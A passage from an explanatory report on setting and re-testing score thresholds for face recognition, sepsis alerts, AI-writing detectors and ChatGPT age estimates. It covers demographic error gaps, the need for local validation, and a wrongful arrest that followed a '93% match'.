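The high rate for Black volunteers came almost entirely from women. FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

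The normal curve describes the gap between Black and White women quite well. At thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75, their false positive rates are what one would expect if scores for mismatched faces were about 1.6 standard deviations higher for Black women. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases the relative gap. Black women's false positive rate is about five times White women's at 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and roughly 100 times at 0.80.

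If the person searched for is in the database in one search out of ten, about 99% of the matches returned for White women at a threshold of 0.80 are correct, compared with 53% for Black women. An officer who knows only that 80% of matches are correct overall would trust the matches for Black women far too much. A false match can make someone a suspect, and the people at risk are mainly other Black women in the database.

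Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, which had been unequal across groups, but made the misses unequal instead. TPIR ranged from 83.0% for Black men to 99.0% for Asian men, so the software missed about one in six Black men who were in the database and one in a hundred Asian men.

This is an improvement, because a false match can put an innocent person under investigation, whereas a miss usually leaves the police without a lead, which is still bad for victims of crime. The Home Office says that these searches can also help to identify missing or dead people, and a miss then can harm the person in the photograph or their family. A threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise in this test. Compared with 0.80, it cuts the FPIR for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lowers the overall TPIR by only 1.6 percentage points. The national database is much larger, so its false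 positive rates would be higher.

### What 401 volunteers can establish

Some of these figures are based on very few people. The 0.04% for White volunteers has a standard error of 0.04 points, which is what a single volunteer with a false match would produce. The ratio of 5.5% to 0.04% is nearly 140, but one more false match for a White volunteer could halve it. For Black women, the standard error is 2.6 points, which puts the true FPIR between about 5% and 15%. The existence of a gap is much more certain than its size. The laboratory found that chance alone would produce differences as large as those between White and other volunteers, or between Black women and Black men, less than once in 1,000 tests.

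The laboratory ran several comparisons without adjusting for their number, which increases the risk that one of them looks significant by chance. The two results above would remain significant after any reasonable adjustment, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) might not.

A finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. At 0.85 the laboratory considered the variation in FPIR too small to test, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. At 0.90 none of the 60 Black women had a false match. By the rule of three, up to 5% of women like them could still have a false match over about ten searches, compared with up to 0.75% for the volunteers as a whole.

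The laboratory treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant or unimportant in practice. A smaller test makes it easier for a biased system to meet the significance criterion. A buyer should therefore ask for the upper bound on each group's error rate and decide whether that bound is tolerable.

### The mix of searches and the make-up of the database

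The National Physical Laboratory also concluded that the demographics of the people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. It recalculated the results as if the probe images followed police arrest numbers for England and Wales, and counted who appeared as the top wrong candidate in non-mated searches:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share at a threshold of 0.70 |
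|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women had made up 37% of the wrong candidates at 0.70, and White men 4%. The mix of searches therefore strongly affects the totals, as the laboratory says. But a group's share of the total does not measure its members' risk. Black women account for about 1% of the searches in this calculation and 9% of the wrong candidates, so the algorithm's bias is still clear. Part of that excess comes from the test database, which held equal numbers of photographs from all six groups, while a real custody database has relatively few Black women.

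Mansfield rescales results for NEC's NeoFace to two imaginary watchlists, using the same threshold of 0.56, and shows how much the error rate depends on the database. A list of 10,000 people with the profile of London arrests would give an expected FPIR of about one in 920 for Black women and one in 5,800 for White men. With a list of 1,000 based on arrests in South Wales, the highest rate is one in 32,000, for White men, and the rate for Black women is below one in 100,000. Mansfield suggests that forces could use stored volunteer photographs to check a particular watchlist this way before each deployment, which would be far cheaper than a new field trial.

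### How Idemia compares

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) found no errors, and so no inequality, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981. Differences appeared outside that range. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a setting where the average is 2.0%, a little below Cognitec's average at 0.80. It gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a setting where the average is 90.0%, a little below Cognitec's average at 0.90.

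| Volunteers | Idemia FPIR at 2212 | Idemia TPIR at 8640 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 1.1% | 87.4% |
| White men | 1.9% | 92.0% |
| Asian women | 2.1% | 93.5% |
| Asian men | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Black women | 3.8% | 82.0% |
| Black men | 0.8% | 88.8% |

With Idemia's software, Black women again had the highest rate of false matches, but it was about three and a half times the rate for White women, compared with roughly 100 times with Cognitec's software. The laboratory did not find the differences in FPIR at this setting statistically significant. At the strict setting, Idemia's software missed Black women most often, while Cognitec's missed Black men most often. A force that changes supplier therefore cannot assume that errors will affect the same group most.

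Idemia's result is strong evidence that developers can make these gaps much smaller. The wide separation between scores for correct and incorrect matches also makes it possible to set a threshold that suits every group, at least for good photographs. With stills from security cameras, some correct matches would probably score below 3981, and the test does not show how many or whose.

The Home Office may also use the algorithm for searches in which an officer photographs someone in the street. A false match then affects both the person in the database and the person photographed, who may face further questioning. On test pictures taken with a smartphone, the range of thresholds that produced no errors was slightly wider, from 2751 to 3981.

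### NIST's findings, then and now

The wider evidence comes from NIST, which tests algorithms from many developers. Its 2019 report on demographic effects found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often varied by a factor of less than three. In good photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China showed the reverse pattern.

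NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) tested database searches by isolating one factor at a time. One experiment searched mugshots of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 White men in a similar age range. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold to produce a chosen FPIR for White men, then measured the FPIR at that threshold for other groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that African American women had higher false positive rates with many algorithms but not all, and that the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

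With some algorithms, false positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches with about 858,000 visa-style photographs against 728,000 pictures taken at borders. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that FPIR is 0.2% for East European women. With one algorithm, FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of their non-mated searches return a stranger. With another, no group's FPIR is more than three times that of East European women.

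The 200-fold gap is partly due to the database containing over three times as many East Asian women as East European women. For a single comparison, the gap is nearer 60-fold. When few members of a group are enrolled, the gap in FPIR can instead be smaller than the gap for a single comparison. In an example from NIST, the database contains fewer than half as many West African women as East European women. FPIR is 19 times as high for the West African women, but their rate for a single comparison is about 50 times as high.

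Sex and age add to these differences. In a 2022 talk, Grother described an algorithm whose threshold was set to give an FPIR of 0.1% for men aged 30 to 45. The rate was about 0.9% for women of the same age, and it exceeded 3% for women in one age group. NIST's current material on one-to-one matching includes another algorithm, whose threshold has a nominal false match rate of one in 33,000. When the software compared people of the same sex, age group and country, the actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

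NIST attributes the gaps in false positive rates to training data that lacked diversity and to developers who did not train for equal rates. Some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. According to NIST, leading algorithms still generally produce more false positives for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though it stresses that there are exceptions. A provider's claim that the industry has solved the problem is therefore weak evidence without results for the provider's own algorithm and version.

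### Blurred and low-resolution images

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on better pictures than police use. NIST's partly convincing reply is that false positive rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, so better cameras will not remove the problem. But NIST accepts that poor images may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully measured this effect.

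The British tests have the same limitation. Mansfield explains that photographers usually took a second picture if the first was out of focus or the volunteer's eyes were shut. The pictures were also taken too close together in time to show the effect of ageing.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested three modern face matchers on degraded mugshots in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*. They took each person's newest photograph, blurred it to five different degrees or shrank it from 224 pixels across to as few as 28, and searched for that person among older photographs. In every case, the correct person's match score fell, while the highest score for anyone else barely changed.

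The ArcFace matcher ranked a wrong person first in over 1% of searches for women with the strongest blur, and in more than 10% at 28 pixels. The researchers call this a false positive identification rate (FPIR), but it differs from the usual definition because the right person was always in the database and there was no threshold. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between Black and White people.

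These results imply that a fixed threshold gives some protection against blur. If wrong scores do not rise, blur causes misses rather than extra false matches. But a force that lowers the threshold to recover lost leads risks more false matches. Suppose that poor images reduced every correct score in the Cognitec test by 0.10 and left wrong scores unchanged. TPIR at 0.80 would drop from 99.0% to 91.9%. To restore it to 99.0%, the force would have to lower the threshold to 0.70, where FPIR is 32.6% overall and 71.6% for Black women.

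Results from artificially blurred mugshots may not hold for real camera footage. Bhatta and colleagues aligned the faces beforehand and did not combine blur with compression, awkward angles or obstructions. Norman and colleagues tested several problems together. When computer-generated faces were turned, dimly lit and covered by dark glasses or masks, ArcFace's accuracy at picking the right person out of six fell from 95.6% to 88.4%. On real photographs from the web, its accuracy was 82.7% even before the researchers degraded them, well below the 95% to 99% in earlier tests of such systems. The 2026 study of rank-1 consensus, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

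Changes at the scene can affect recognition as much as the algorithm does. During Mansfield's trial in Cardiff, extreme heat made the cameras fail, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new video were smaller and less frontal, and the system recognised significantly fewer people, although nobody had changed the match threshold. Relaxing the settings for face detection, the step that finds faces before matching, restored the earlier accuracy. Similar changes in London also increased recognition, but they let through poorer face images, which were more likely to produce false matches.

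Crowds also hid people from the cameras, which a force would not have discovered by testing only on a quiet street. At a threshold of 0.60, TPIR was 91% when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the system recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Converting scores to probabilities does not avoid these problems, because the conversion is also based on test data. The standard demonstration is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which compared several ways of making a classifier's stated confidence reliable. Ovadia and colleagues trained and calibrated image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. Accuracy and calibration both worsened. Temperature scaling worked well on clean pictures but lost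 much of its benefit on corrupted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks held up better, but its performance also declined.

The classifiers in that study sorted pictures into categories and did not search for faces, so the study's figures do not apply to face recognition. However, the surveillance video results of Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism affects face recognition too. A police force that calibrates its system on custody portraits has no grounds for trusting the probabilities it gets from night-time video.

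### Choosing a remedy

Operators could set a separate threshold for each demographic group. In the Cognitec test, thresholds of 0.75 for White men and 0.85 for Black women would give FPIRs of 1.6% and 1.2%, which are much closer than the two groups' rates at any shared threshold between those values. But a person or another program would have to decide which group an unknown person in a blurred picture belongs to. Of the volunteers, 24 had mixed or other backgrounds and fit none of the six groups. Applying different rules by ethnicity would also raise legal and ethical objections. NIST notes that systems normally use one threshold because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture.

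The method in the *FairCal* paper sorts faces into clusters by their numerical templates and calibrates the scores separately in each cluster, so nobody has to record a person's ethnicity. It still needs image pairs labelled as the same person or different people, and these must resemble the faces and images in use.

NIST recommends the simpler approach of setting the shared threshold to limit FPIR for the group with the highest rate. This is the better default because it protects everyone without having to classify people, though it causes more misses. It works only if the tester has included enough people from the worst-affected group, and a test on 60 Black women is weak evidence for choosing a nationwide threshold.

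Refusing to search with very poor images is safer than lowering the threshold for them. A lower threshold recovers some correct matches, but if the scores between different people don't also fall, it produces many more false matches. Bhatta and colleagues point out that software can easily estimate blur and resolution, and that a police force could run experiments like theirs on its own matcher to set a minimum image quality.

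Such a quality check will lose some leads, and it may affect some groups more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and that a badly adjusted camera can capture very tall or short people's faces at a poor angle. A force should therefore record whose images it rejects. A quality check also won't prevent false matches between lookalikes in clear photographs.

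Even with these remedies, a force needs to test locally. This requires probe images from its own cameras, a database with its own mix of people, and enough volunteers from each group to detect a difference that matters. NIST suggests running these searches in bulk offline, which allows thousands of trials without involving the public.

### What monitoring can miss

The Home Office says it will monitor the accuracy and fairness of the new national service in use, and that police can change the settings if necessary. The easiest data to collect are the least informative. They include how many searches return a match, how the scores are distributed, how good the images are and how often the software fails to find a face. A sudden change in any of these is still a reason to investigate.

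Without known answers, however, very different error rates can produce the same figures. Suppose that 100 of a force's 1,000 searches are mated, TPIR is 99% and FPIR is 2.7%. The system returns about 123 matches, of which 80% are correct. Later the mated searches fall to 25 out of 1,000 and FPIR rises to 10.1%, perhaps because the database has gained more lookalikes. The system still returns about 123 matches, but only 20% are correct. More scores near the threshold might indicate the change, since wrong matches tend to score close to it, but blur can also lower the scores of correct matches.

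Checking returned matches against independent evidence would reveal this change, but not the matches the system missed. The overall error rate can also stay steady while errors fall for one group and rise for another.

A force can fill part of this gap by running test searches whose answers it already knows. It could keep a fixed set of volunteers' photographs, with only some of the volunteers enrolled in the database, and rerun the searches after every change of software or database. It would also need new pictures of the volunteers taken at the scene to detect changes in the cameras or the lighting. The volunteers would have to include enough people from each demographic group, or the test results would hide the same differences between groups as the overall figures do.

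## Re-testing a threshold at a new site: hospital alerts, AI-writing detectors and age estimates

Hospitals, universities and chat services also act on scores from software that a provider developed and tested elsewhere. Some of them later learn the right answer, so they can check a threshold more easily than police can, but others rarely learn it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when a score reaches the hospital's threshold.

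Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on their own patients after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alert multiplied the odds that a patient had sepsis by about 1.9, its likelihood ratio.

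Doctors had already treated most of the patients the model identified. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays the model flagged.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened. A model developed this way can do well by recognising patients doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

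Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that each health system has to tune the model and set its own thresholds. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. Epic is right that different users need different thresholds, but a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

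Later studies supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the original model and says that hospitals used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in two Houston emergency departments, a threshold of 6 had a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and the median warning time was zero minutes.

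### The revised model at new hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the original everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

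| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Visits with sepsis | Visits without sepsis that raise an alert | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases, and if Emory copied Michigan's 14, it would get many more false alerts. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were more often correct, so the base rate does not explain the pattern. MetroHealth's alerts did better because the model was better at distinguishing its patients with sepsis from those without it. The researchers suggest that the model works best on infections patients already have when they arrive, and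 less well on the complicated cases that develop in large specialist hospitals.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, tested the version without local retraining, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity was 62% and that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Error rates at this threshold varied widely by age. The model missed 65% of cases in patients under 34 and wrongly flagged 32% of stays without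 sepsis among patients over 69.

Those figures use each patient's highest score, but staff see alerts one at a time, and the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it. At Tufts, muting for eight hours after each alert reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, better-timed alerts. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

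The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits and 11.4% of alerts were correct. The figures were 2.0% and 5.9% under a public health definition, and 1.2% and 6.8% under one based on the federal quality measure. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct under any definition.

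An accurate alert does not necessarily help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links Epic's model to better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. The study identified cases from billing codes, so the fall may partly reflect staff looking harder for sepsis and recording milder cases.

### AI-writing detectors

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays for plagiarism, added an AI-writing detector in 2023. A score of 30% means that the software attributes 30% of the text to AI, not that there is a 30% chance the student cheated.

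Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that real use was producing different results from its laboratory tests. It ran the detector on 800,000 academic texts from before the release of ChatGPT and reported that, at scores over 20%, it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. False positives were more common below 20%, so it marked those scores with an asterisk. Teachers had objected to hiding low scores altogether, but since July 2024 Turnitin has highlighted no text when the score is below 20% (University of Melbourne, *Accessing and interpreting the AI Writing Report*). It also withholds the number for scores from 1% to 19% (Turnitin, *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*). This is a sensible use of a threshold, based on a large test.

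A rate of 1% still leads to many accusations. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays and the detector catches 90% of the machine-written ones:

| Machine-written essays | Honest students flagged | Machine-written essays flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 30% | 70 | 2,700 | 2.5% |

When cheating is rare, a larger number of honest students are at risk of being flagged, and a flag is weaker evidence of cheating. By May 2023, Turnitin had processed 38.5 million submissions and scored 9.6% of them, about 3.7 million, as more than 20% AI-written. If the false positive rate was the full 1%, about 350,000 of those flagged documents were entirely human-written.

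A student also submits many essays. If each essay has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 40 essays is 33%. The errors are probably not independent, since false flags are likely to cluster on a few students, as false face matches did on a few volunteers.

Turnitin also reports a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, but explains it as the share of highlighted sentences that a human wrote. That is a share of alerts, like the 3.1% in the dispute over Western Australia's cameras, so it would rise in a class where hardly anyone used AI.

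### Non-native writers and the choice of threshold

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that AI-writing detectors were more likely to flag English text by non-native speakers. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported that the detectors labelled more than half of the non-native students' essays as AI-generated, though detectors have changed since then.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that academics who were not native English speakers had sent to an editing company. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Editing by native speakers raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so better English does not reliably protect an author from being falsely flagged. Because none of the writers were native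 speakers, the study cannot measure how their false positive rates compare with those of native speakers.

Part of that range reflects badly chosen thresholds. In *Who Writes What* (2025), a detector called GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, LLMDet, still flagged 75% at 0.95.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution set each detector's threshold to keep false positives within a "policy cap", just as a police force can set one to keep FPIR at a tolerable level. They compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages by four language models. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

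The threshold that best separated human from AI text varied greatly by genre. For Pangram, it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. This difference matters less than its size suggests, because Pangram separated the two kinds of text so well that many thresholds would have worked. The results for RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, are more worrying. Its best threshold for news articles was 0.9989, and even at that threshold it wrongly flagged 78% of the human-written ones.

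The economists chose these best thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. Their human texts were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. They included no student essays, so a university that adopted their thresholds would be using them at a new site.

More recent tests confirm that the best commercial detectors rarely flag professional writing. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. By the rule of three, zero errors among 99 authors is compatible with false flags for up to 3% of such authors. The detectors caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of it when the model had imitated a particular author.

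Human text that AI has lightly edited causes more trouble. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts to which a language model had made extremely minor changes. Pangram flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the university's rules. If students are allowed to correct their grammar with AI, the flags are false accusations.

Changing the threshold may not help. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged about 80% of abstracts that AI had edited within publishers' guidelines, at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. It detected fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after "humanizer" software had disguised them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to one such tool a year earlier, so a detector that withstands one humanizer may not withstand another.

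The University of Wisconsin-Superior tells its staff, in *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, that the result is inconclusive and that a high score is not necessarily evidence of misconduct. Turnitin is more confident in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*: "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". The university's position is safer, because the chance that a flagged paper contains AI writing also depends on how common AI writing is among the papers checked.

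### Age estimates in ChatGPT

OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). OpenAI acts on the score directly. Under the rule in its *Building towards age prediction*, anyone whose age the system cannot estimate with confidence gets the under-18 version. Since August, that version has been a separate service with stronger protections and parental controls, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Estimates can change, so an adult may lose full access after months of ordinary use. Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 group can regain access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Android Authority.

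There seem to be no published error rates for this system. Defaulting to the safer treatment is reasonable, because an adult treated as a child can correct the mistake, while a child who gets the adult version has little reason to. But if the system misjudged 1% of adults, 10,000 in every million would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

### Who bears the errors, and who finds out

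| | Sepsis alerts | AI-writing detectors | ChatGPT age estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alert | Staff lose time; the patient may get unnecessary treatment | An honest student faces an accusation | An adult loses access or has to prove their age |
| Cost of a miss | The patient gets treatment late | Honest students compete with machine-written work | A child gets the adult version |
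| Does anyone learn the truth? | Usually within days, though definitions differ | Rarely | Mostly when an adult verifies their age |
| Who can re-test? | The hospital, on its own records | The university, in part | OpenAI, or outsiders with volunteers of known age |

The hospital has the best chance of discovering a bad threshold. A university can measure false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did with old applications. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled those essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the paper also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. The paper could not measure how often the detectors missed AI writing, because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI.

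Appeals to OpenAI show only that its system mistook some adults for children. They leave out misclassified adults who did not appeal and nearly all children whom the system mistook for adults.

### Running a local validation

The safest way to begin is a silent test, in which the software scores real cases but nobody sees the scores. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both did this. Live alerts can distort a test of sepsis software. The usual definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the "case" it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which used live alerts. A university can run a silent test on archived essays with the names removed.

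The organisation then has to label the cases without looking at the scores. It should fix its definition in advance, because the choice of definition nearly halved the share of correct alerts in Boston. If a computer assigns the labels, people need to check a sample. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records, which is too few to reveal much. If those records came from all visits, only about one would have involved sepsis. In *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection*, physicians in Stockholm reviewed 426 records from a sample stratified to include enough cases of each kind. The software's labels had a sensitivity of 95%, and 92% of the sepsis cases it identified were real.

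Each year it gets harder for a university to obtain essays it can reliably label as human or machine-written. Essays from before ChatGPT are certainly human, but they become less representative as courses and students change. New human samples have to come from supervised writing, and machine-written samples from current language models answering the university's own essay questions. Some prompts should ask the model to imitate student work, because testing only with plain prompts makes a detector look more accurate than it is.

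The sample size depends on the rarer outcome. These are approximate minimums for 95% confidence, assuming independent cases:

| What the organisation wants to establish | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of about 60%, to within 5 points | 370 patients with sepsis, or over 12,000 visits if 3% involve sepsis |
| 15% of alerts correct, to within 3 points | 540 alerts |
| False positive rate no higher than 1% | 300 human essays with none flagged, or 475 with one flagged |
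| False positive rate no higher than 0.5% | 600 human essays with none flagged |

Essays should come from different students, and each group that matters needs its own sample. Tufts had over 30,000 hospital stays but only 54 sepsis cases in patients under 34, so its estimate of 35% sensitivity for that group could be off by 13 points either way.

A university can set the threshold so that the share of its own human-written essays flagged as AI stays within its policy cap. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) does this with 30,925 abstracts and a limit of 1%. The university should then measure the errors on a separate set of essays. A threshold based only on human writing limits false accusations even as new language models appear, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will catch their output, so the university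 has to re-test detection with each major release.

Before switching the alerts on, the organisation should write down which results would lead it to switch them off. Suppose a hospital will tolerate up to nine false alerts for each true one, so at least 10% must be correct. It checks 200 alerts a month and suspends the system if 12 or fewer are correct. If the underlying rate of correct alerts were still 10%, a count that low would occur in only about 3% of months. The hospital also needs to track missed cases, because a model can keep its alerts accurate by raising very few.

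This rule keeps a system running until there is good evidence against it, which is defensible where a false alert takes up ten minutes of a nurse's time. A university that uses a detector to accuse students should instead leave it off until the upper bound on its false positive rate is below the cap. After any software update, the detector should stay off until the university has repeated the test.

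## Deciding what to tell the person who acts on a score

Local tests can give an organisation reliable error rates, but the person who acts on a result often sees only a number or the word "match". In December 2023, a sergeant told an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, that face recognition software had found a "93% match" for a man on security footage. The match was to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Eight months later, a deputy arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child.

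### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon, with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is suing the city, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. Most of this account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives one side's allegations but quotes the officers' own notes and warrant application.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photographs. A sergeant there emailed the result to the investigating officer, who wrote in his notes that the pictures "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant's email did not include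 the number of candidates, the other candidates' scores, or a warning that the result was only a lead.

The officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, the officer replied, "I'm convinced it's you." In January a restaurant manager picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had earlier described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lives 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

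The warrant application repeated the "93% match" and noted that the manager had chosen the same man as the software. It left out the phone call, the licence plate search, the "regular customer" remark, the distance to Dillon's home and the quality of the pictures. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon was arrested on 26 August and spent a night in jail. News4JAX obtained body camera video of the arrest (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*, 2026). Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

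The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads", and the sheriff of Jacksonville said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. But the judge read the 93% in the warrant application, while the caution was in a policy document.

### Mistaking similarity for probability

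Similarity scores are not probabilities, so a "93% match" does not mean there is a 7% chance that the man in the picture is someone else, though many people would read it that way. Even a properly measured error rate would not justify that reading. It would be an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

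Suppose tests show that only one stranger in a million scores 93 or more. A search of ten million people will then return about ten strangers who score that high. If the man in the footage is in the database and also scores 93 or more, he is one of about 11 candidates. Before anyone considers other evidence or compares the 11 more closely, each has about a 9% chance of being him. An officer who commits the fallacy would put that chance at 99.9999%. If the man isn't in the database, the chance is zero for every candidate.

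Even a correct identification does not establish guilt, because the person in the picture may have been a bystander or have an innocent explanation. An officer who reads a score as the probability of guilt therefore makes two mistakes, treating the score as the probability that the identification is correct and treating a correct identification as proof of guilt.

### How scores and labels influence untrained people

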